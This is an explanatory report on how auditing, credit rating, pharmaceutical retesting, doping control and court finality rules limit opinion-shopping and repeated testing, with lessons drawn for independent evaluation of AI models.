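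According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Item 304 of Regulation S-K requires the company to disclose whether the auditor resigned or was fired, whether its reports over the past two financial years contained an adverse or qualified opinion, whether the board or its audit committee approved the change, and whether the auditor and the company had disagreed. Staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, extends the period for disagreements to the day the auditor left, which matters because a disagreement that leads to a dismissal is likely to be recent. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosures, and file that letter publicly.

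The company must then disclose whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand about a specific transaction or the kind of opinion the auditor might give. In a 2008 filing that PLI reproduces, a company stated that it had not consulted PricewaterhouseCoopers about either before hiring the firm. Item 304 was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Subpart 229.300*, a reprint of the federal regulations.

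Another rule covers the stage when a company sounds out other accountants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its *AS 6105* applies when a company asks an accountant other than its current auditor for a view. Before giving one, the accountant should ask the company's permission to consult the current auditor, who may reveal that managers dispute the auditor's advice. The accountant should not write a report on a hypothetical transaction, because the accountant could not know whether the current auditor had already reached a different conclusion. Any written report must say that only the named recipients may use it. The standard covers spoken advice only if the accountant concludes that the company will rely on it as an important factor in a decision.

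An English court went further in a dispute about a fire. According to the law firm BCLP's *Try before you buy*, a company called Eco Top wanted to replace its expert witness, and the court inferred that the expert had reached an unfavourable conclusion about the fire's cause. The court allowed a new expert on condition that Eco Top disclosed the first one's opinions, including a normally confidential note of a meeting with its solicitors. Under a similar condition, an AI developer could change laboratories but would have to provide the first laboratory's report along with the second's.

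### How often companies succeed

Early US studies looked at companies that changed auditors after an unfavourable opinion. The new auditors were not significantly more likely to give a favourable one, so researchers concluded that opinion-shopping was futile. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping*, instead asked what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching.

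Lennox used data on companies that switched auditors and companies that stayed to estimate each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it replaced its auditor and if it kept its auditor. Companies that shop for opinions should tend to switch when replacing the auditor lowers that chance and stay when it raises it. Suppose a struggling company has an 80% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and a 60% chance from a new one. It gains by switching, even though the new auditor will probably give it a bad opinion too. The early studies would have counted a switch followed by another bad opinion as evidence against shopping. In Lennox's UK data, the difference between the two probabilities strongly predicted which companies switched.

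Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to US companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. Item 304 already applied to these companies, so disclosure had not eliminated the practice. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audits, were more likely to disapprove of dismissals motivated by shopping than of others. But independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Managers may have pushed them out, or they may have resigned to avoid being associated with the dismissal. In either case, the company lost people who might have objected the next time.

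Newton and colleagues used the same approach for opinions on internal controls. They studied 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, all starting with an auditor from one of the Big Four, the largest international audit firms. Companies dismissed their auditors in 322 of these. The estimates suggest that companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made different decisions about keeping or dismissing their auditors.

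The timing of the dismissals supports this interpretation. Auditors usually settle their opinion on internal controls late in the financial year, so a company trying to avoid a bad opinion has reason to wait. Using their main measure of shopping, Newton and colleagues found evidence of it in all nine analyses of dismissals in the second half of the year, and in none of the nine for the first half. The evidence was weaker when they excluded companies that had moved to firms outside the Big Four. It was strongest in cities where audit firms competed closely for clients, which suggests that having more assessors to choose from can make assessments less reliable.

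The results of these studies depend on how well their models predict the opinions auditors would have given. The studies also cannot show that the auditor a company avoided was right, since some companies may have been escaping a false fail. The best evidence that shopping produced false passes comes from Newton and colleagues, who also found signs of shopping among a group of 1,124 company-years in which nobody reported a material weakness at the time but the company later corrected errors in its accounts.

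A company might instead seek a more lenient person within the same audit firm. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies succeeded in opinion-shopping by changing audit firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing the partner in charge. An earlier study in China found shopping among partners, so using a new team from the same organisation does not always protect against shopping equally well.

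In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change auditors regularly, on the theory that an auditor with a fixed term has less reason to please its client. Critics replied that compulsory changes would increase competition for clients and let a company pass off opinion shopping as a legal obligation. The PCAOB later dropped the idea. Newton and colleagues' results on competition support the critics, at least where the company picks the next auditor.

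### Honest ratings that are still too high

Bond issuers can shop for credit ratings in much the same way. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that obtains ratings from several agencies and publishes only the most favourable. The agencies are honest and their ratings are right on average, but the published ratings are still too high if investors do not allow for the selection.

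As with the best of several test scores, the bias grows with the size of the errors. If two agencies score a simple investment out of 100 and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1 point too high on average. For a complex investment with a standard deviation of 10 points, it will be almost 6 points too high. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that the growing complexity of investments before the 2008 financial crisis could have inflated ratings without any agency becoming less honest. More competition would increase the bias by giving issuers more ratings to choose from.

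AI evaluations resemble ratings of complex investments because testing laboratories use very different tasks and elicitation methods. Standard methods would reduce what developers gain by shopping for a favorable assessor, but could also make every laboratory miss the same danger. Requiring developers to publish every assessor's result would prevent selective reporting without making the methods uniform.

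Having investors order the ratings would also reduce the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warned that the market for ratings could then collapse. There is some evidence that who pays affects the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

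### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the assessed party can no longer choose or pay its assessor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

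The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, it changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
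4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made back-checks at some of these factories, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

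Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. In the back-checks, 59% did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

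The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms working under both systems, so the drop was not simply because the new system attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, with auditors in the new system still putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

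About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

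The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements, and a higher fee without checks would leave auditors free to take side payments. An AI regulator that copied only the random assignment should not expect the same results.

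Back-checks may be easier to arrange for AI models than for factories. Emissions change between visits, but a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the first laboratory tested. Choosing the reference test is the difficult part. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, whereas two AI laboratories may disagree because one is better at eliciting the model's abilities. If the reference test is weak, paying laboratories to match it would reward them for missing dangerous abilities.

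### Withdrawing an opinion in public

An auditor may also learn that its own opinion was wrong. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, an auditor has no duty to keep investigating after it signs a report. But if it receives information that it would have followed up during the audit, it must find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts already existed on the date of the report. It must act if those facts would have changed the report and would matter to people still relying on it.

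The company normally has to make the correction by issuing revised accounts with a revised audit report and explaining why. If working out the effect would take a long investigation, it should immediately tell people to stop relying on the old report. If the company refuses, the auditor informs every member of the board, then tells regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report. PCAOB's *AI 22*, an interpretation of the standard, applies the standard to auditors who have resigned or been dismissed, so a company cannot hide a mistake by replacing the auditor who made it.

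Quietly replacing the old report would not be enough, because investors may already have bought shares or lent money based on it. The auditor usually doesn't know who they are, so a notice to regulators may be the only practical way to reach them. A public withdrawal also preserves what the auditor originally said, which others need to judge how reliable the auditor is.

The grounds for reopening are narrow. An audit opinion is wrong if it relied on a factory that never existed, but not because a real factory burned down after the audit. PCAOB's *AS 2901*, due to take effect on December 15, 2026, also requires a response when an audit turns out to have been deficient, unless people are probably no longer relying on the report. If the PCAOB revokes an audit firm's registration, companies can no longer include its reports in new filings and generally need another firm to redo the audits, even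 if they were happy with the original opinions, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*.

### Proposals for AI developers

AI developers have more power over their assessors than listed companies have over auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which outside testing is mostly voluntary, each developer negotiates its own confidential contracts, and the public sometimes does not learn who did the testing. Evaluators also need developers' permission to test future models before release, so they may soften their findings even if they are unpaid. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, but they also propose restrictions on such organisations.

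Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for access, independence and reporting, so that developers cannot shop for an auditor who will accept weaker ones. They also suggest a public tracker listing each company's lead auditor and that auditor's recent conclusions. This would make a replacement visible, much as Form 8-K does. To provide the rest of what Item 304 requires, the tracker would have to show whether the previous auditor had disagreed with the developer.

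The proposals would give a developer a way to challenge a false fail without hiring another auditor. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft report, and the auditor would document its objections. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, but they think this is not enough if the auditor hopes for more work from the same client. They suggest that the money could come instead from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers. There is little evidence on how well these options work, so they do not choose between them, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They would not let the developer pay for audits meant to provide high assurance.

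Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for a large share of their income. Other professions often cap that share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Audit firms could find this hard to meet when only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Outside funding would ease this problem. The Gujarat results suggest combining it with independent assignment and checks on the auditors' work.

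Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. One who hopes to join a developer may go easy on it, and one who has just left may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. They concede that long periods could exclude too many of the field's few experts, and suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they assess.

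The paper also recommends a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors and revoke their credentials. But such a body can also come under pressure. A September post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) described a striking improvement in the PCAOB's inspection results for the Big Four and asked whether the firms had improved or a deregulatory SEC had made the inspectors more lenient. The post acknowledged that any answer was speculative, because much of the PCAOB's work is not public. An inspector of AI auditors would be easier to trust if outsiders could check some of its work.

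Finally, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when they no longer apply. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers use it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. This addresses a different problem from AS 2905. If the developer updates its model, the old result may still be correct for the old version. But if the laboratory discovers that a broken tool kept the model from attempting half the tasks, the result was wrong from the start and the laboratory should withdraw it.

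There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit, so a developer could keep a pass by calling a major update minor.

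## How laboratories limit retesting

Some drug manufacturers used to retest a failing batch until one result passed, then release the batch and ignore the earlier results. Nobody outside a factory sees its laboratory repeat a test, whereas investors can see when a company replaces its auditor. A US federal court examined this practice, known as "testing into compliance", in 1993, and the ruling shaped the FDA's retesting rules.

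### The Barr case

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), the government sought an injunction against Barr, which made 60 drug products. FDA inspectors had criticised its plants in 1989, 1991 and 1992. The government argued that a single failing result, even from one tablet in a million, meant the batch failed unless the company could show the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch failed only if further tests confirmed the first result.

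District Judge Wolin rejected both positions. He called the government's rule extreme, because a failing result can come from a miscalculation or a faulty instrument when the drug itself is fine. But he also rejected Barr's procedure for cases where a first check of the laboratory's work was inconclusive:

1. Two more analysts retested the same sample.
2. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results.
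3. If the average passed, Barr released the batch.

Many drugs must contain between 90% and 110% of the labeled amount of active ingredient. Under Barr's procedure, a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would pass, with an average of 90.3%. If the method is only accurate to within a point or two, those results give no reason to think that 91% is closer to the true amount than 89%. Wolin ruled that a company cannot justify releasing a batch when only half or two thirds of its results pass. The company must start an investigation before it retests, and its written procedure must specify when testing ends.

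Judge Wolin did not say exactly how many passes would outweigh one unexplained fail. According to a footnote based on an FDA inspector's testimony, three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough, "but possibly 7 of 8". BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) reports that some companies then adopted a "seven replicate rule", which it criticises as having no scientific basis. The article blames Wolin for the rule, but he had called the number a matter of scientific judgement and warned against applying any fixed retesting rule to every case.

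The government asked for the recall of 15 batches, and Wolin ordered Barr to recall 12. Eight of these had failed both the first test and the retests, and Barr had released them after a new sample passed. Another was a batch of aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8% of the labelled codeine, below the 75% minimum for any tablet. Barr tested 50 more, found nothing wrong and released the batch. But this test measures variation between tablets, so the 50 good tablets did not contradict the result for the weak one. The product had had similar problems before, and there was no evidence that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

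Wolin allowed Barr to leave a batch of another drug, propylthiouracil, on the market. In that case the company had documented its analyst's errors and retested with the correct reference standards.

A few months later, the FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) told inspectors not to treat the ruling as binding precedent, but it turned much of the ruling into instructions. For example, if a laboratory investigation was inconclusive, a company could not run two retests and release the batch based on the average of all three results.

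### The FDA's procedure

The FDA's 2022 guidance is advisory, but it explains mandatory regulations. A company must investigate a failing result even if it has already rejected the batch.

The investigation begins in the laboratory, if possible before anyone discards the test solutions. A supervisor checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference standards. If the supervisor suspects that an instrument briefly malfunctioned, the analyst can run the same solution through it again. A normal second reading would suggest that the instrument, not the drug, caused the first result.

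An analyst who makes an obvious mistake, such as spilling some of the sample, should record it immediately and not finish the test just to see the result. Otherwise, the laboratory could keep a spoiled test if it passed and throw it out if it failed.

If the laboratory finds no clear error, the company's quality unit leads a wider investigation into how the company made the batch. It reviews the production records and checks whether the problem has happened before. If it finds, for example, that a worker added too little of the active ingredient, then the failing result was correct, and the company must reject the batch and check any others the same mistake could have affected.

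This wider investigation may include retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst who is at least as experienced as the first. The company must follow a plan that sets the maximum number of retests in advance, based on how variable the method is, and it cannot change that number after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the planned retests, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. Extra retests should be rare, and the quality unit must first approve a protocol that explains how the company will treat the new data.

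The laboratory must also report every result, so the company cannot choose which ones to show. How much the retests count in the quality unit's decision depends on what the investigation found:

| Finding | First result | Retests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear laboratory error | Invalid, but stays on file | Replace the first result |
| Problem with the batch | Confirmed | Cannot save the batch |
| No cause found | Still counts | Count alongside the first result |

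To invalidate the first result, the company must document something that happened during the test and could reasonably have caused the failure. A passing retest alone is not enough. Neither is a statistical test showing that the first result is an outlier (unusually far from the others), because in a chemical test this does not explain why the result is unusual.

BioPharm International objects to making companies investigate before they retest. If the limits are two standard deviations either side of the average, about 5% of results will fall outside them by chance even when the product is good. Laboratories then waste time looking for causes that don't exist, and may blame an error that never happened to close the investigation.

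This is a reasonable objection to investigating every failure of a noisy test, and it would also apply to the developer whose AI model solved 53 of 100 hacking tasks. It is weaker for precise chemical tests, which rarely fail a good batch by chance. Wolin made a similar distinction when he let Barr average first results with retests in microbiological assays, which are naturally more variable, as long as every retest passed and the company used an outlier test before discrediting a first result.

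Like appeals, the FDA's procedure mostly corrects false failures, because a calculation error that lets a bad batch pass does not trigger an investigation. The guidance partly addresses this by advising companies to be cautious about results that are low but still within the limits.

### Why the FDA looks at individual results

In the first example in the FDA's guidance, the specification is 90% to 110% of the labelled amount. A batch tests at 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average of the three, 90%, is within the limits, but the FDA says the retests tend to confirm the original failure. All three results suggest that the batch is at or near the lower limit. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true strength runs from about 87.5% to 92.5%.

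A second batch scores 80%, and its retests give 85% and 105%. The average is again 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 57% to 123%. The FDA says the retests do not confirm the first result, but may be unreliable because they vary so much. The company needs to find out whether the method is faulty or the sample is uneven. Reporting only the average would hide the difference between the two batches.

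Averaging is the normal way to reduce random error, and the FDA allows it if the written method calls for it from the start. For example, a method might require the laboratory to measure each solution three times and treat the average as one result. But the laboratory cannot start averaging during an investigation, when it knows the first result failed.

In the third example, the first result is 89.5%, just below the limit. Seven retests then give 99.0%, 98.9%, 99.0%, 99.1%, 98.8%, 99.1% and 99.0%. The retests differ by at most 0.3 points, while the first result is about 9.5 points below their average. If the method is always this precise, random variation cannot explain the first result. The first test probably had an error that the laboratory could not find.

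The FDA says the quality unit might release this batch, partly because seven retests passed. The company has also completed a full laboratory investigation and found nothing unusual in production. Its manufacturing process has a good record, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. If the company concludes that the cause lay outside manufacturing, it must also work out how to prevent the same laboratory error from happening again.

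Once the company has rejected a batch, it can run any number of further tests to find the cause, because a lucky pass can no longer get the batch released.

The FDA still finds companies breaking these rules. In an April warning letter, *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (2026), it criticised a maker of skin products for releasing batches after they passed retests, without properly investigating the original microbiological failures.

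In July, FDA's *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026) described a company that had not adequately investigated 51 failing results from the water it used to make drugs. The company took new samples and retested until it got passing results. It also closed some of the valves where it had found microbes until their samples passed, but could keep drawing water from other valves on the same system. The FDA noted that microbes do not spread evenly through such a system, so a failing result at one valve can indicate a problem with all the water.

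Another July letter went to a Nebraska maker of veterinary drugs. According to *FDA Warning Letter* (2026), a trade news report, the company had a confirmed failing result and retested three bottles. Two failed, but the company averaged the three results and released the batch.

### A and B samples in doping control

Sports authorities use a second test to protect the athlete they are testing. The athlete pours a urine sample into two bottles, the A sample and the B sample, and seals them while an official watches. The laboratory tests the A sample first. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can have the B sample tested.

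Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), a positive A sample proves the presence of a banned substance if the B sample confirms it, or if the athlete waives the B test and the laboratory doesn't perform it. A laboratory can also split either sample and use one part to confirm the other. According to Sport Integrity Australia, this Code takes effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, the 2021 Code applies, which has the same basic rule for A and B samples.

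Requiring two positive samples makes a clean athlete much less likely to fail. Suppose a test wrongly flags one clean athlete in 1,000 and catches 95% of those who have doped. If errors in the two samples are independent, both samples will be positive for only one clean athlete in a million, while the detection rate falls to about 90%. The protection is weaker if both samples share an error, for instance because the method mistakes a harmless substance for a banned one.

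If the B sample does not confirm the first result, the charge that a banned substance was present usually fails. Officials may still have a case, because WADA treats the use of a banned substance as a separate violation. They can prove use with reliable data from one sample if they have a satisfactory explanation for why the other did not confirm it.

Officials also cannot freely retest an athlete's sample while a case is under way. New Zealand's version of the rules, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 6*, requires the authority to get the athlete's consent or a hearing body's approval for further analysis after notifying the athlete of the charge. This makes it harder for officials to respond to a disappointing result by searching for a more damaging one.

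### Testing old samples with new methods

A negative result is easier to reopen. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) allows WADA or the organisation that ordered the original test to have a stored sample reanalysed at any time. Other organisations with authority to test the athlete need permission from one of these two. The time limit for bringing a case is ten years for samples collected in 2015 or later, and was eight years for samples from the 2012 London Olympics.

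According to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), laboratories re-analysed 2,727 samples from those Games, which led to 73 anti-doping violations. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second figure can be higher because one disqualification may move several athletes up, for example from bronze to silver and from fourth place to bronze.

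Most of the new cases involved anabolic steroids that laboratories detected with a method that did not exist in 2012. The new method could find traces that the original test missed, so re-analysis was much more informative than repeating the old test would have been. About 2.7% of the re-analysed samples led to violations, but this figure does not measure how common doping was at the Games, because officials chose those samples partly by risk.

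The laboratories used new methods but looked for substances that were already banned in 2012, so athletes did not have to meet a standard introduced after they competed. Athletes also keep the right to a B-sample test. ITA (2026) confirmed this when it announced positive results from samples that laboratories had reported as negative at the 2016 Rio Games.

### Who benefits when results conflict

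Drug regulators and sports authorities resolve conflicting results in different ways:

| Conflict | Usual outcome | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A batch fails without explanation, then passes | The fail still counts, and release requires a full investigation | Patients |
| A batch fails because of a proven laboratory error, then passes | The pass replaces the fail | The manufacturer |
| An athlete's A sample is positive but the B sample is negative | The charge of presence fails | The athlete |
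| An old sample was negative, but a better method gives a confirmed positive | The new result can lead to a sanction | Other competitors |

The difference is partly due to the harm each kind of mistake can do. A manufacturer that wrongly rejects a batch loses money but can usually make another, whereas a weak or contaminated batch could harm many patients. A false positive in a doping test can keep an athlete out of competition for years. A false negative harms the athlete's rivals, but officials can partly correct this later by moving them up the rankings.

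It also matters who controls the second test. Anti-doping authorities hold an athlete's B sample, so the athlete cannot keep testing it until it comes out negative. A drug manufacturer holds its own samples and investigates its own failures, and it can save a valuable batch by finding a laboratory error. Protecting patients therefore depends on complete records that FDA inspectors can check, sometimes long after the company has sold the drug.

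## How courts close cases and when they reopen them

Courts can stop repeated attempts to get a different result more directly than drug regulators can. A manufacturer can retest a batch in its own laboratory without telling anyone, but someone who loses a lawsuit needs a court to hear the case again, and the court can refuse. Courts have therefore had to decide when a case is finished and which mistakes justify reopening it.

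### Rules against a second case

Claim preclusion prevents a party from relitigating a claim that it raised or could have raised in an earlier case, as Bloomberg Law's *Justices Toss New Defense Preclusion in Lucky’s Trademark War* (2020) explains. In the United States, it generally has three conditions:

1. The first case ended in a final judgment on its merits, and not, for example, because the plaintiff chose the wrong court.
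2. Both cases involve the same parties, or people with a close legal tie to them.
3. Both cases concern the same claim, which Faegre Drinker (2020) describes as arising from the same transaction or a "common nucleus of operative facts".

Suppose a driver crashes after a garage repairs her brakes. She sues the garage for the damage to her car and loses. She cannot then sue it for her injuries from the same crash, because she could have included them in the first suit.

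Later events can create a new claim. The clothing companies Lucky Brand and Marcel Fashions fought over trademarks in lawsuits in 2005 and 2011. Marcel argued that Lucky Brand could not use a defence in the second case that it should have pressed in the first. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2020, because the second case involved different trademarks and later conduct. According to MBHB's *Supreme Court Rules That Lucky Brand Is Not Precluded*, claim preclusion generally does not cover anything that happens after the first complaint. An AI developer that retrains its model could likewise argue that the new version raises a new question, if the change is real.

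The condition about parties leaves a loophole, since a loser could ask a friend to bring the case again. Menaka Kalaskar's *Opinion Recap* describes how the Supreme Court dealt with this in 2008. Greg Herrick had lost a lawsuit over government records, and his associate Taylor then sued for the same records. The Court held that the first judgment did not automatically bind Taylor, but told the lower courts to check whether he was acting as Herrick's agent.

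Issue preclusion prevents a party from reopening a single question, even in a lawsuit over a different claim. It applies only if the first court actually decided the question and its judgment depended on the answer. For example, a landlord sues a tenant for March's rent, and the tenant says the lease is a forgery. The court finds the lease genuine and orders the tenant to pay. When the landlord later sues for April's rent, the tenant cannot argue forgery again. But if the first judge had also remarked that the heating worked, the tenant could still dispute that, because the judgment did not depend on it and neither side had much reason to argue about it.

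The doctrine of functus officio, Latin for "having performed the office", binds the decision-maker. The leading Canadian case is *Chandler v. Alberta Association of Architects* (1989), which Union Gas' *Book of Materials* (2010) reprints. Once a tribunal has made a final decision within its powers, it cannot revisit it because it has changed its mind, made a mistake or learned that circumstances have changed. It can reopen a decision only if a statute allows it, or to correct a slip in the written decision.

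In that case, a review board investigated a bankrupt firm of architects, made 21 findings of unprofessional conduct, and imposed fines and suspensions. The board had no power to do this, since its job was to report to the architects' association and consider making recommendations. After the courts cancelled its orders, the board wanted to continue the hearing and do its proper job. Three of the five judges allowed this, reasoning that a void decision was no decision, so the board had not finished its work. The two dissenting judges thought the board had finished when it issued its final report, and that people could never feel secure if tribunals could repair their own failures this way.

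### Appeals

The losing party must appeal within a fixed time, and the appeal goes to a different court, which usually works from the record of the first trial. The party can therefore have the first result checked without getting another chance to win by luck.

Steven Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) argues that appeals can be a cheap way to find mistakes, because losing parties often know whether the court got their case wrong. Suppose an appeal costs $10,000 and winning it is worth $50,000. If a party that lost because of a court's mistake has a 60% chance of winning, an appeal is worth $30,000 to it on average, so it will appeal. If a party that deserved to lose has a 10% chance, an appeal is worth only $5,000, so it will not. If the first court gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the appeal court can correct 60 of those mistakes by hearing only 100 cases.

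This works less well when another attempt takes almost no money or effort, as is often true of AI evaluations, because parties that deserved to lose will try again too. It also requires someone who wants the mistake corrected, as the loser of a lawsuit does, and a developer will not appeal an undeserved pass.

### One fair opportunity

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government from putting someone in jeopardy twice for the same offence. In *Burks v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court explained how this applies after an appeal court overturns a conviction.

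Burks robbed a bank and pleaded insanity. Three experts testified that he was mentally ill. The prosecution's two experts disagreed, though one gave an ambiguous answer about whether Burks could control his conduct. The jury convicted him, but an appeal court found that the prosecution had not produced enough evidence of his sanity. It told the trial court to decide whether to acquit him or hold a new trial.

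The Supreme Court ruled that Burks could not be retried, even though he had asked for a new trial himself. The prosecution had already had "one fair opportunity" to offer whatever proof it could assemble, and the Constitution does not allow a second trial so that the prosecution can supply what it left out of the first.

The Court distinguished this from trial error, such as a judge misinstructing the jury or wrongly admitting evidence. If an appeal court overturns a conviction for that reason, the prosecution can retry the defendant, because the ruling has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty. A retrial serves the defendant's interest in a trial free from error and the public's interest in convicting the guilty.

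A similar distinction separates a faulty test from a sound test with a disappointing result. The losing side will prefer to blame the test. In a criminal case, the appeal court decides which explanation is right, but a drug manufacturer whose batch fails a test first investigates its own laboratory.

### When a trial counts as complete

Prosecutors can also try a defendant again after a hung jury, one that cannot agree on a verdict. *Double Jeopardy and Prosecution Appeals* (2001), a report by the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, describes the procedure there. The judge first asks the jury for a unanimous verdict. After at least two hours and ten minutes, the judge can accept a verdict agreed by ten of the twelve jurors. If the jury still cannot decide, the judge discharges it. This does not acquit the defendant, and prosecutors usually try the case again. If the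 second jury also fails to agree, they normally do not seek a third trial.

A trial is complete only when it produces a verdict under the agreed voting rule, not when the jury has heard all the evidence. A judge may discharge a jury because something has gone wrong, and a serious irregularity can undo a verdict that looked complete. In one English murder case, for example, the irregularity was that some jurors had used a ouija board in their hotel to try to contact the victim.

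Repeating a trial after a hung jury is much less dangerous than repeating it after an acquittal. Suppose that in a weak case each jury has a 10% chance of convicting, a 60% chance of acquitting and a 30% chance of failing to agree. One retrial after a hung jury raises the chance of conviction from 10% to 13%. Unlimited retrials would raise it only to 14%, because most juries that agree will acquit, and an acquittal ends the process. If the prosecution could also retry the case after an acquittal, one retrial would raise the chance to 19%, and unlimited retrials would eventually produce a conviction.

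An AI assessor could safely repeat an inconclusive evaluation for the same reason, as long as either a pass or a fail would end the process. But the assessor would have to define "inconclusive" beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could call any unwelcome result inconclusive and ask for another evaluation.

### Reopening a civil judgment

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) lists the grounds on which a US federal court can reopen a final civil judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (2025) sets out the grounds and their time limits:

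| Ground | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| Mistake or excusable neglect | A reasonable time, at most one year |
| Newly discovered evidence | A reasonable time, at most one year |
| Fraud | A reasonable time, at most one year |
| The judgment is void | A reasonable time |
| Enforcing the judgment in future would be unfair | A reasonable time |
| Any other reason that justifies relief | A reasonable time |

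The last ground could make the others unnecessary, so the Court allows it only in extraordinary circumstances. In the BLOM Bank case, victims of Hamas attacks and their families sued a bank for allegedly helping Hamas. They repeatedly told the trial judge that they did not want to add to their complaint, but after losing the case and an appeal, they asked to reopen the case so that they could add to it. The Court refused, partly because they had deliberately passed up earlier chances. A developer that chose not to use its best test set-up, and asked for another test only after failing, would be in a similar position.

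New evidence also counts only if the party could not have found it in time with reasonable effort. Under the rule, as given in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, asking to reopen a judgment does not suspend it, so the loser must still obey it while the court considers the request.

Even a very serious defect does not keep a case open forever. In *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a lower court had ruled against a company in 2015 after it failed to answer a lawsuit over $50,000 in unpaid invoices. The company received a letter demanding payment in 2016 but did not challenge the judgment until a marshal seized money from its bank account in 2021. It then argued that the judgment was void because the other side had not properly notified it of the lawsuit. The Court held that a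 party must raise even this argument within a reasonable time. It pointed out that the law routinely sets deadlines for challenging other legal errors, even though time does not cure most of those either.

### Reopening an acquittal

English law once had almost no way to reopen a valid acquittal. That changed after the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, in which a private prosecution of the suspects had failed. The inquiry suggested that the law should perhaps allow another trial if strong new evidence appeared. The Law Commission studied the idea, and Parliament adopted a version of it in Part 10 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, which sets these conditions:

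1. The offence is on a list of serious crimes, most of which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.
2. There is new and compelling evidence. "New" means that nobody presented it in the earlier proceedings. "Compelling" means that it is reliable, substantial and highly probative on the issues that were in dispute.
3. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, consents in writing.
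4. The Court of Appeal finds that a retrial is in the interests of justice and orders one. It considers whether a fair trial is still possible, how much time has passed, and whether police or prosecutors were careless or slow.
5. Prosecutors have not applied before. They can make only one application for each acquittal, even if it fails.
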